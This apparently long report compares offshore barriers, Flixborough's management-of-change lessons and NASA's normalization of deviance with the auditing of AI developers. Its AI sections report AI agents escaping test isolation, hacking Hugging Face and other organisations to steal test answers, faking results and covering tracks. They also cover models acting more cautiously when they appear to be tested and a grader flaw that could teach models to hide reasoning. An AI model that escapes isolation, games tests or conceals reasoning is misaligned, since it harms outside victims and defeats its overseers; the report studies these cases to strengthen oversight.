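This is better follow-up than BP managed at Texas City, and it suggests that specific findings, a published comparison and a return visit get equipment fixed. It doesn't show how much of the repair was due to the inspections, because oil prices had risen steeply since the years of neglect and the industry reported spending about £1.5 billion on the integrity of its installations in 2008. It also doesn't show that accidents fell. In 2008 Steve Walker of HSE said that leaks were rising, while Allen said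 that large leaks had fallen from about 20 a year to four or five. Both could be right if they were counting leaks of different sizes.

The repairs may not have lasted everywhere either. Blocked deluge nozzles turned up at Fulmar A 17 years after KP3 ended. *Offshore Deluge Systems* (2025), an August notice from Step Change in Safety, the industry's own safety body, warned of inconsistent test results after decades of testing carbon steel systems that use raw seawater.

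### Barriers that must survive the accident

Norway has required barriers by regulation since 2002, and its rules are more explicit than KP3's templates about what to test. A barrier needs functionality (it has the intended effect), integrity (it is in place and intact when needed) and robustness (it still works when conditions differ from the plan). Companies must set verifiable requirements for each property, covering people as well as equipment. A company might require a control-room operator to start releasing pressure within a set time, and verify this in a drill. PSA wrote the guidance partly because companies had mainly treated equipment as barriers and neglected the role of people.

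The regulator also runs an annual survey of risk levels, known by its Norwegian initials RNNP. Operators report how often they tested barriers such as gas detectors and deluge valves, and how many of the tests failed. These tests produce data much faster than accidents do, but operators run them themselves, so a low failure rate could mean good equipment or easy tests. According to PSA's *Barrier memorandum*, the surveys and inspections together showed substantial differences in how companies understood the barrier rules.

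The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows why robustness needs its own test. In April 2010 oil and gas burst out of a well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers on the rig. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting rams on the seabed, should have sealed the well but failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later found a wiring fault in one of its two control pods and a drained battery in the other. It also concluded that the drill pipe had buckled, so the rams cut it off-centre and left the well open. A thorough auditor could have found the electrical faults by testing each pod separately. The buckling was harder to foresee, because a routine test with the pipe in its normal position would not have revealed it. Senior managers were on the rig for a safety tour at the time, but Wilkinson notes that they apparently concentrated on personal safety rather than the controls against a blowout.

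### Do larger inspection teams find more?

Deep inspection takes more people per visit, and the best evidence on whether that is worthwhile comes from the same waters. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) covers 2,008 annual inspections of production platforms off Texas between October 2003 and September 2010. The inspectors worked through a checklist rather than auditing one barrier. They checked paperwork, such as whether pressure charts were available, current and legible, and watched the operator trip safety devices. About 70% of the visits had a single inspector.

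The regulator may send more inspectors to worse platforms, so the study used the weather to make a fair comparison. Inspectors travel by helicopter, and when high winds close off part of the district, those due to go there join colleagues visiting platforms that are still within reach. Some platforms therefore get extra inspectors for reasons unrelated to their condition.

The researchers measured patchiness as the standard deviation of wind speed across five weather buoys. Each additional metre per second of patchiness added about 0.062 inspectors to the average team. They then estimated how much sanctions rose with patchiness and in effect divided that by the rise in team size. The table gives the results. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

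| Outcome per inspection | Average | Effect of one more inspector | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 0.455 | +0.176 | 0.740 |
| Orders to shut down a piece of equipment | 0.483 | +0.516 | 0.620 |
| Orders to shut down the whole platform | 0.034 | +0.252 | 0.118 |
| Accidents and spills in the next 12 months | 0.109 | −0.120 | 0.197 |

Only the effect on platform shutdowns is statistically distinguishable from zero. An extra inspector added about one shutdown order per four inspections, compared with an average of one per 30, though the plausible range is wide, from 0.02 to 0.48 orders per inspection. The method gives extra weight to visits where the team grew to three or more. A plain regression shows the same pattern. Teams of three ordered 0.115 more shutdowns per visit than single inspectors, while teams of two did not clearly differ from them.

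Muehlenbachs and colleagues offer two explanations, that larger groups of inspectors see more and that they are harder to pressure. Platform staff reportedly told inspectors "there goes my bonus" to discourage a citation, and a shutdown can cost a large platform over $900,000 a day. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013), reported that inspectors who knew the operator better imposed milder sanctions.

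The study can't show that the extra sanctions prevented accidents. The estimated fall over six months, 0.147 incidents per platform, is larger than the average number of incidents (0.055), which is a sign of noise. Serious events are too rare for 2,008 inspections to settle the question. The increase in sanctions is still a reason to send three people instead of one to an audit that could delay a model's release, though the evidence comes from a single district with an unusual way of assigning staff.

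### The isolation around an AI hacking test

AI developers test whether their models can break into computer systems, partly to decide which safeguards to apply. For safety, they run the model as an agent in an isolated environment with practice targets and little or no outside connection. This isolation is a barrier in the offshore sense, and an auditor could examine it in depth as offshore inspectors do.

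The central event in the bow-tie is an agent under test acting on a computer outside the test. On the left are at least four possible causes: someone connects the environment to the internet by mistake, the boundary software has an unknown flaw, the instructions point to a real organisation, or someone leaves working passwords inside the environment. The barriers against these include a check of the set-up before each run, a short list of permitted connections, security fixes applied promptly, a second person who reviews the instructions, and the model's own training to refuse attacks on outsiders.

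The consequences on the right are stolen data, damage to a stranger's systems, and an agent that keeps operating where the company can't see it. The barriers against them are an alarm on unexpected outgoing traffic, someone with the authority to stop every running agent, and a way to warn the victim quickly. The alarm, the decision to stop the agents, and the stop itself correspond to the gas sensor, the operator, and the valve.

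| Step | What the auditor asks for | An answer that should worry her |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The document that describes the isolation, and the decisions that depend on it | Nobody has listed the connections that remain open |
| Performance standard | Which connections are allowed, how fast an alarm must sound, and how fast a run must stop | "Appropriate monitoring" |
| Test records | Every attempt to test the boundary, including the failures, with the model used | Only passes, or tests with a weaker model |
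| Overdue work | Open security fixes and unread alerts, with their ages | Nothing is overdue because nothing has a deadline |
| Live test | A harmless attempt to reach a server that the auditor controls, without telling the person on call | An offer to send a dummy alert to that person's phone |
| Bypass | Who can open a connection or silence an alarm, and a log of each occasion | The engineer with a deadline can do both alone |

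The dummy alert is like forcing the signal from the control room. It shows that the phone rings, but not that the system would have detected the agent leaving. An auditor should time the whole loop, from the connection attempt until the agent stops.

Isolation is the barrier that failed at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software at the boundary and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals, so preventing harm depended more on isolation.

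The barriers on the right-hand side of the bow-tie did no better. During the attack the agents carried out about 17,600 actions, roughly five a minute. OpenAI took at least a week from the first bad behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Credentials on four other platforms were also compromised. If an alarm and a stop had together taken one hour, the agents would have carried out about 300 actions at that pace, under 2% of the total. They might still have done real damage in that hour, but with a response time of a week, the right-hand barriers were useless against an attack that was over in days.

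Anthropic's failures had a more ordinary cause. In July 2026 Anadolu Agency reported, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that misconfigured evaluations dating back to April had led to break-ins at three real organisations. The barrier that mattered was the check of the test set-up. An auditor does not need to anticipate a new kind of attack to discover that a test environment can reach the internet, and one who tried the connection in April or May might well have found the problem.

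The evidence on Meta and Google is less specific. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models for METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents across all the major companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These include escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts to cover tracks, so the total doesn't show how often isolation failed at any one company.

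METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The logs would also be useful to an auditor, because each escape is an unplanned test under real conditions. PSA similarly notes that offshore companies can use real alarms and incidents to check whether a barrier met its requirements.

### Hazards that nobody has drawn

A bow-tie covers only the events and causes that somebody thought to include. Allen, who was working in the industry in 1988, recalled that two days before Piper Alpha he would have called the loss of an entire platform inconceivable. An AI model can also find routes that the builders of the test environment did not know about.

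One reply is to start from the harmful event and work outwards, so that at least some barriers don't depend on the cause. OpenAI's breach came through an unknown flaw and Anthropic's through misconfiguration, but an alarm on unexpected outgoing traffic could in principle have caught both. This is a reason to spend more audit time on the right-hand side of the diagram than PSA's usual preference for prevention would suggest, at least while the causes are poorly understood. PSA accepts that nobody can identify every incident in advance, and asks for barriers with some margin and for people who can respond to situations the equipment wasn't built to handle.

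Starting from the event still requires someone to imagine it, and this approach works best for harm that happens at a definite moment, such as a connection to an outside server. If a model slightly distorted a company's safety research over several months, there would be no obvious point at which an alarm should sound. An auditor can miss fewer events by drawing a new bow-tie for every unfamiliar kind of incident in the logs and by asking staff outside the safety team what they would add, though neither will find everything.

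Barriers can also fail together. Occupational Health & Safety's *Three-Year Probe of UK Offshore Industry Finds Problems* (2007) reported HSE's warning during KP3 that broken equipment not classed as safety-critical could seriously affect safety-critical equipment. Deluge systems, for example, rely on detectors, pumps and pipework that have reliability problems of their own.

Suppose two barriers each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 100. If half of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, both fail about one time in 19. A bow-tie diagram with two barriers on the line looks the same in either case. For AI isolation, the shared cause could be one wrong setting that opens the connection and also turns off the logs, or one engineer who can override everything. An auditor who has examined one barrier in depth is fairly well placed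 to find a shared cause, because she has a list of the people, settings and software it depends on and can check whether the next barrier depends on any of them.

An AI agent trying to finish its task may try one route after another until something works. Refinery and offshore engineers mostly do not have this problem, since corrosion doesn't seek out the weakest damper. A failure rate from random tests is therefore of little use in predicting whether such an agent would escape. The live test has to include a determined attempt to escape, by skilled people or by a model at least as capable as the one the company plans to test.

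Finally, many AI safeguards have no numerical standard. HSE's *Water deluge systems* gives 10 to 12 litres per minute per square metre as the minimum to protect most of a platform against pool fires, but there is no agreed figure for how well an AI system's isolation must hold. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, since KP3 found unmeasurable standards throughout a mature industry, and Norway allows qualitative requirements as long as someone can verify them. An auditor can also ask for numbers that don't require estimating the chance of an escape, such as the share of test runs with working alarms, the minutes from first contact to shutdown, and the age of the oldest unfixed flaw at the boundary.

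These numbers would need an expiry date. Ten to twelve litres a minute remains a useful figure for years because pool fires don't grow more intense over time, but a boundary that held against last spring's model may not hold against this autumn's. An isolation test result should name the model used in the test and expire when the company starts testing a stronger one.

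## Reviewing plant changes, and AI models that change every month

A safety test covers only the version of the system tested. Chemical plants deal with this through management of change, which requires changes to a hazardous process to be reviewed and approved before they are made. Engineers usually cite the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, to explain why this is needed.

### The bypass pipe at Flixborough

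The Nypro works at Flixborough made a raw material for nylon. In one section, hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed under pressure through six reactors in a row. On 27 March 1974 staff found the fifth reactor leaking, and the next morning they saw a crack in it about six feet long. According to the report of the official inquiry, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the managers then met and decided to remove the fifth reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. They treated the connection as a routine plumbing job.

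The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The two reactors also stood at different heights, so the pipe needed bends. At each end it joined a bellows, a flexible section that lets pipework expand. Staff calculated that the pipe could carry the flow, and that a straight pipe of that kind would hold the pressure. Nobody calculated the effect of the bends, which turned the pressure into a sideways force that the bellows could not take. The manufacturer's guide warned against this arrangement without proper support, but nobody consulted it. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe rested on scaffolding, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2004).

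The bypass held for two months. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* explains that the bypass could withstand normal conditions, but the bellows were likely to fail at about 10.3 bar. The plant's safety valves opened only at 11 bar, so they could not protect the bellows. On 1 June the bypass gave way and a cloud of cyclohexane exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room.

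The inquiry found no sign that managers had knowingly risked lives to resume production, but concluded that their wish to restart had led them to overlook the danger. The post of works engineer had been vacant since early that year, and the man covering it was trained mainly in electrical work. The two most senior managers were chemical engineers. Nobody on site had both the training to see the problem and the authority to stop the restart. The crack came from an earlier change that nobody had thought through, in which staff diluted small leaks with cooling water that contained nitrates, and the nitrates corroded the steel.

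### What the American rule requires

Mundy notes in a separate article, also titled *Flixborough 50 Years On*, that few people appreciated the idea of management of change in 1974. It became law in the United States 18 years later. Congress had ordered OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, to require written procedures for managing change, according to the agency's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*. Industry groups petitioned against the new rule, and OSHA suspended four of its paragraphs, including the one on managing change, according to the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Final Rule; Administrative Stay*. OSHA lifted the suspension in August 1992 after deciding that the original deadlines were feasible.

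Paragraph (l) of the rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to buildings and other facilities that affect the process. It exempts a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Fitting a new valve of the specified type therefore needs no review, but replacing a reactor with a bent pipe does.

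The table lists what a company must do before making a change. The examples apply each requirement to Flixborough and to an AI developer that wants to replace a grader, the software that scores a model's answers during training.

| Requirement | At Flixborough | For a new AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Calculate the forces on a bent pipe | Explain what the grader rewards and why |
| Effect on safety | Ask how the bypass could fail | Ask what bad behaviour could earn a high score |
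| Operating procedures | Stop letting pressure rise above normal during start-up | Change what staff check during the training run |
| Time limit | Set a date for removing the bypass | Say which training runs may use it |
| Authorisation | Get approval from a mechanical engineer | Get approval from someone outside the training team |
| Training | Tell operators that the plant has become weaker | Tell the staff who monitor the model |
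| Documents | Replace the chalk drawing | Update the record of how the company trained the model |

The requirement on operating procedures would have mattered at Flixborough. During start-up, at least one technician used to let the pressure rise a little above its working level and then vent it. The inquiry stressed that this was safe in the plant as originally built, but the bypass reduced the safety margin.

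The rule also requires a safety review before a significantly modified plant starts up, a new review of the hazard analysis every five years, and a compliance audit every three. A three-year gap between audits is tolerable only if the company reviews changes properly in the meantime. Chevron made a similar argument about training during the rulemaking. It asked for refresher courses every three years instead of annually, because management of change would already require training for each change (OSHA, 1992). OSHA adopted the three-year interval.

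### How well it works

The evidence is mostly about failures. *Management of Change* (2001), a bulletin from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, examines two accidents from 1998, when the rule had been in force for six years. At the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a storm cut the power and left a large drum about 7% full of hot, tarry oil. The staff had no written procedure for emptying a partly filled drum, although an internal team had recommended one after a similar incident in 1996. The bottom of the drum felt cool and its sensors showed about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum, so the supervisor and operators met and decided they could open it. The core was still hot, and vapour poured out and caught fire, killing six people. A heat calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but no engineer was at the meeting.

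A new catalyst had left sludge that blocked a reactor at the CONDEA Vista plant in Baltimore. A supervisor wrote the night shift a one-line instruction to clear it with steam. He meant a short burst, but the workers applied steam continuously and the reactor exploded, injuring four people. The board concluded that change review must also cover unusual situations and departures from normal procedure, and that riskier changes need more senior approval. Neither case was an emergency, so the staff had time to get advice. The board's judgement that a better process would have avoided both accidents is plausible but comes from hindsight.

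*OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Barab, 2012), a presentation by a senior OSHA official, reports the results of a special programme of refinery inspections between 2007 and 2011. Management of change accounted for 92 citations, or 9.0% of those under the process safety rule, and 39 of the 92 were for failing to establish or implement the procedure at all. In a similar programme at chemical plants, it accounted for 5.5%.

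That works out to roughly one citation per refinery inspection and one for every three or four chemical plant inspections that led to citations. The difference doesn't show that chemical plants managed change better, because a refinery inspection took about 1,000 hours and OSHA designed the chemical inspections to be much shorter. Citations will also undercount the problem, because an unrecorded change leaves no paperwork for an inspector to read. None of these figures shows how many accidents the rule has prevented.

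OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* lists changes that refineries made without review, such as a new alarm setting, a bypass around a control valve, a different interval between pipe inspections, and a shed used as a temporary control room. One refinery put off replacing six wrongly sized relief systems without reviewing the decision to wait. Some companies set no time limit on temporary changes, or set one and ignored it. At Texas City, staff made changes before anyone approved them.

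Companies also tend to leave organisational changes out of these reviews. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article from the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when staffing changes, mergers and budget revisions need review. The firm bets that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel professionals have read it. A policy of reviewing such changes would have required Nypro to ask who could approve pipework before leaving the works engineer's post empty.

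### When is a model a replacement in kind?

Besides releasing new models, AI developers retrain models already on the market, edit system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message), give models new tools, adjust filters, replace graders and reorganise safety teams. Any of these changes could matter as much as a new release. For example, OpenAI temporarily weakened its models' refusals before the Hugging Face attack, and a reviewer would have had reason to question that change to a safeguard.

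Few changes at an AI developer are true replacements in kind. Moving an unchanged model to identical servers is one, and returning to an earlier approved version is nearly one if the tools and filters around it are also the same. Retraining a model with the same recipe is not, because nobody has a specification of the model's behaviour to check the new copy against. A pipe's specification lists its diameter, material and strength, but for a model the company mostly has test scores.

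The EU takes a looser approach. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under EU law, including outside evaluation of risky models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip the outside evaluators if it shows, partly through benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that a "similarly safe or safer" model can also be exempt from the duty to publish summaries.

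Some exemption of this kind is sensible, since evaluators are scarce and a small, weak model doesn't need as much scrutiny as the company's strongest. But the term covers more than replacement in kind. OSHA's exemption applies when the new part meets a specification that engineers have already reviewed, whereas the European one relies on the company that benefits from it to judge overall risk. The bypass at Flixborough ran for two months without obvious trouble, so it would have passed a comparison under normal working conditions.

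Models can also behave differently depending on who appears to be testing them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The average effect was small, but a developer's own staff would run the comparison.

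Small differences can also add up across releases. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests, and each new version lets through a fifth more than the last. A test with 1,000 requests would find about 10 failures for the old version and 12 for the new one, a difference that looks like chance. After six new versions, the rate is about 3% (1.2^6 is 2.99). An auditor should therefore check that the company compares each model with the last one that outsiders fully tested, not with its immediate predecessor.

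### Seven models between two annual audits

Anthropic's system cards show how quickly its models change. In 2025 the company published six, counting one addendum, covering seven models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. The September and October releases were 16 days apart. In February 2026 Anthropic released two more models within two weeks.

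An auditor who came every January would have found seven new models since the last visit. At that pace, 21 new models would come out between audits under the refinery rule's three-year interval. The count omits models that stay inside the company and changes that don't get a system card, such as new prompts and filters.

When models change every month, an annual audit is more useful if it examines how the company reviews changes than if it inspects the model in use on the day of the audit. A dangerous setting that lasts 30 days has about an 8% chance of being live on one randomly chosen day in the year. The records of that change remain after the company reverses it, so an auditor who samples the year's changes can still find it. Shorter checks of the records every month or two would also help.

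### Mistakes that developers disclosed

Several disclosures from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of whether change review would help. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that early versions of Opus 4 had been too willing to follow harmful instructions in system prompts, partly because staff had accidentally left a dataset out of its training. The company noticed the problem before release. A review before the training run would probably have caught it sooner, because the reviewers would only have needed to compare the planned list of datasets with the actual one. OSHA requires a similar check in its pre-startup review, to confirm that builders followed the design.

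On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model already in wide use, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it.

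OpenAI had a review, and some of the reviewers were uneasy. A formal change process would have helped only if an uneasy expert could delay the release and if somebody had reviewed the combined changes as well as each one. The refinery rule covers combined changes through a hazard analysis every five years. A developer would need to review them for every new version.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let graders, the software that scores a model's work, read Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected two earlier models. Such access could train a model to hide suspicious reasoning, the risk that METR had asked Anthropic about in 2025. Because Anthropic knew of this risk, a reviewer of new graders could have asked what each one could read. But a person who has to ask that question hundreds of times will eventually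 forget, so an automatic block on any grader with access to the reasoning would be more reliable.

Elon Musk's company xAI had a simpler failure, involving a prompt instead of training. In May 2025 someone changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said the change had circumvented its review of prompts. Software that refuses unapproved changes might have prevented this, whereas more careful reviewers would not have. A daily comparison of the live prompt with the approved one would have revealed the change quickly.

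### Sorting and sampling one month of changes

Suppose a developer makes 60 changes in a month. It could sort them by whether each change could weaken protection against a catastrophe and whether the developer could undo it before any harm occurred.

| Level of review | Who reviews, and how | Examples from the month |
|---|---|---|
| Quick (40 changes) | One trained person from another team, the same day | New wording about refunds in a shop assistant's prompt; a corrected spelling in a warning |
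| Specialist (14 changes) | A safety specialist, with a written analysis and tests, within days | A web-browsing tool for a released model; a looser filter after complaints of false alarms |
| Full (6 changes) | Model developers, safety and security staff together, with senior approval | A new model; retraining with a new grader; weaker refusals for a hacking test; a merger of the monitoring team with a product team |

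The company also needs to set an end date for the weaker refusals and name someone to confirm that it has restored the normal settings. For the merger, it needs to establish who will have the skill and authority to object afterwards, a question that Nypro missed.

An auditor could read all six full reviews, seven of the specialist reviews and ten of the 40 quick ones. For each, she would compare the time of approval with the time the change went live, and ask a member of staff to explain the reasoning in the file. She would read the quick ones mainly to find changes that deserved more scrutiny, since a team in a hurry has a reason to call its work minor. If four of the 40 belonged at a higher level, a random sample of ten would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of them.

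That sample can't reveal changes that nobody entered. To find them, she has to start from the running system and work back to the register. She could draw 30 changes at random from the logs of what engineers deployed and look for each in the register. If three are missing, about 10% of changes are bypassing review, so the 60 recorded changes imply about 67 in total. If none is missing, the share bypassing review could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

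She should also compare the live prompts, filter settings and access lists with copies from her last visit, and ask for the record of each change she finds. This should be easier than in a refinery, because software usually logs who changed what, while a welder who fits a bypass pipe may leave no record of it.

Gradual changes are the hardest to find because no single day's work looks like a change. In its questionnaire for plants in a voluntary safety scheme, OSHA asks whether throughput has changed from the original design rate, which is a useful way to find such changes. An auditor could similarly ask an AI developer whether the number of agents running inside the company, or the hours they run unattended, have grown since the last safety assessment.

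### Delay and paperwork

Engineers at a company racing its competitors will object that these reviews slow them down. The staff time looks modest. If a quick review takes one person-hour, a specialist review ten and a full review 80, the example month needs 660 hours, or about four full-time staff, which is 0.4% of a thousand-person company. The delay matters more, because a full review might hold up a release by a week or two while competitors ship. Sometimes the delay will turn out to have had no benefit. The Flixborough inquiry estimated that a proper investigation of the cracked reactor would have kept the plant shut for several days, and believed, without being certain, that the extra time would have prevented the disaster.

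The other complaint is that reviews become a formality, and the refinery record supports it. Companies ignored the time limits in their own procedures and approved changes after the work was done. OSHA responded by instructing its refinery inspectors to emphasise implementation over documentation. An AI auditor can similarly ask how many changes the reviewers amended or rejected in the past year. Zero out of several hundred would suggest that nobody is reading them. With the board's permission, she could also submit a deliberately flawed change to see whether anyone stops it, the equivalent of a live test offshore. Keeping most changes at the quick level also helps, because a specialist is more likely to read 14 files a month than 60.

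An engineer could have calculated the force on the Flixborough bellows, about 38 tonnes, from the pressure and the size of the pipe, but even a diligent reviewer can't calculate how a new grader will change a model's behaviour. The guidance attached to the OSHA rule warns that checklists suit stable processes and may miss recent changes, and an AI company's standard tests have the same weakness. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for flattery in April 2025. When reviewers can't predict a change's effect, they can still require new tests, a release to a small group first, and a way to undo the change. Undoing the change worked within days for GPT-4o, but it would not have helped Hugging Face once the agents had broken in.

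Review also depends on reviewers having the right skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. The same applies to a company's own reviewers. For each change in her sample, an auditor can check whether anyone who approved it had the skills to find a flaw in it. At Flixborough, she would have found that none of the six people at the meeting was a mechanical engineer with enough training and authority.

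## NASA's acceptance of known defects before Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and 14 astronauts, to faults that it had seen on earlier flights and accepted. When NASA changed the design of a shuttle part, its engineers had to reassess the hazards, much as a refinery reviews a plant change. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) noted that they did not have to do so when an unchanged part performed unexpectedly in flight.

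The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. She argues that for years before both accidents, technical experts "defined risk away" by treating one departure from expected performance after another as normal. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she concludes that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", although she had first suspected managers of waiving the rules recklessly. Engineering analysis and each successful mission had persuaded people that the next flight was safe.

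### How NASA came to accept burnt O-rings

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built from stacked steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to reach the rings. In a 1977 test the joint opened slightly under pressure, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in writing in 1977, 1978 and 1979, once calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to the last two memos.

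On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. Managers did not report this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup. It changed the joint's classification from 1R (R for redundant) to 1, meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so the joint now needed a waiver. An official at headquarters signed one in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers said headquarters had approved it so that the flight could go ahead, but the official denied this. Many people still treated the joint as redundant, and in February 1985 the top-level review accepted further damage partly because of "redundancy".

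Thiokol also gave NASA a tolerance for ring erosion. After gas damaged two joints in February 1984, its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and they cited a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. NASA kept flying with that margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The ring never sealed, although the calculation had assumed it would. Gas also eroded the ring behind it, but that ring held.

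Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint, which was supposed to hold up flights until someone fixed the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's. Senior managers above Marshall apparently did not know that the constraint existed. It also seems to have covered only the nozzle joints, not the joints between segments, one of which failed and destroyed Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, argued to Mulloy that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joints, it was suspect for the joints between segments too.

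The leak test made damage to the O-rings more likely. Technicians pumped air between the rings before each flight, and at high pressure the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the test pressure at the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because a test at lower pressure could miss a faulty ring.

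By June 1985 Thiokol had also found that an O-ring at 50°F failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes. Challenger's joints were at 31°F when it launched on 28 January 1986, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

### How foam strikes became routine

Foam insulation covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's specification did not allow chunks of it to come off during launch, but debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. Some of the largest pieces came from a hand-sculpted foam ramp near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. When NASA classed an event as an in-flight anomaly, engineers had to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch.

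| Flight | Damage | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece missing from the ramp | Repaired the shuttle's heat tiles and closed the anomaly without addressing the foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece missing, and the largest area of tile damage so far | One office closed it as an "accepted flight risk", another as not a safety issue |
| STS-56, April 1993 | Tile damage over a large area | Closed it as "in-family", meaning within past experience |
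| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits on the shuttle | Tried fixes over nine flights, then closed it when shedding was back to its usual level |
| STS-112, October 2002 | A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece missing from the ramp | Declined to call it an anomaly and assigned an "action" instead |

The change of label in October 2002 mattered because an action did not have to be finished before a launch. NASA's photo analysts had recommended calling the loss an anomaly. The programme's managers made the action due on 5 December, after the next scheduled launch, and later moved the date past Columbia's flight. The readiness documents for Columbia do not discuss the loss, and the rules did not require them to.

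At the review before the flight in between, the tank's manager, Jerry Smelser, argued that no shuttle had suffered dangerous foam damage in 112 flights. He also said, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area. It had counted only the 61 most recent flights, treated flights without usable pictures as flights without foam loss, and included a second ramp that had never shed foam. The board estimated the true rate of loss at about one flight in ten.

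The record of 112 flights was weaker evidence of safety than it sounded. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a risk of up to 2.7% per flight, which would mean about a 24% chance of a disaster over ten flights. NASA was trying to launch ten flights in under 16 months to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

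On 16 January 2003, foam from a ramp on the external tank struck Columbia's wing. In 1988, after a similar strike on Atlantis, mission control had told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera. This time managers declined to request pictures. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up.

NASA had recorded four of the ramp's six earlier foam losses. It overlooked the other two until the board asked it to go through old pictures.

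### Did the managers know better?

The Challenger commission judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan did. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission found that Marshall's and Thiokol's managers either knew the joints were dangerous or ought to have known, and that they did not warn senior officials. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, thought that officials altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" so that they could certify flights on schedule. The engineers' objections also count against Vaughan's reading. Some had objected since 1977, and on the night before the launch Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold, but company executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay.

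But a July 1985 memo by Roger Boisjoly, one of those Thiokol engineers, partly supports Vaughan. He wrote that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure while tests continued, but that he feared a catastrophe now that the second ring had eroded. Her account therefore seems to explain the years up to mid-1985 better than the six months that followed. The Columbia board adopted her term, but this isn't independent confirmation, since *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents.

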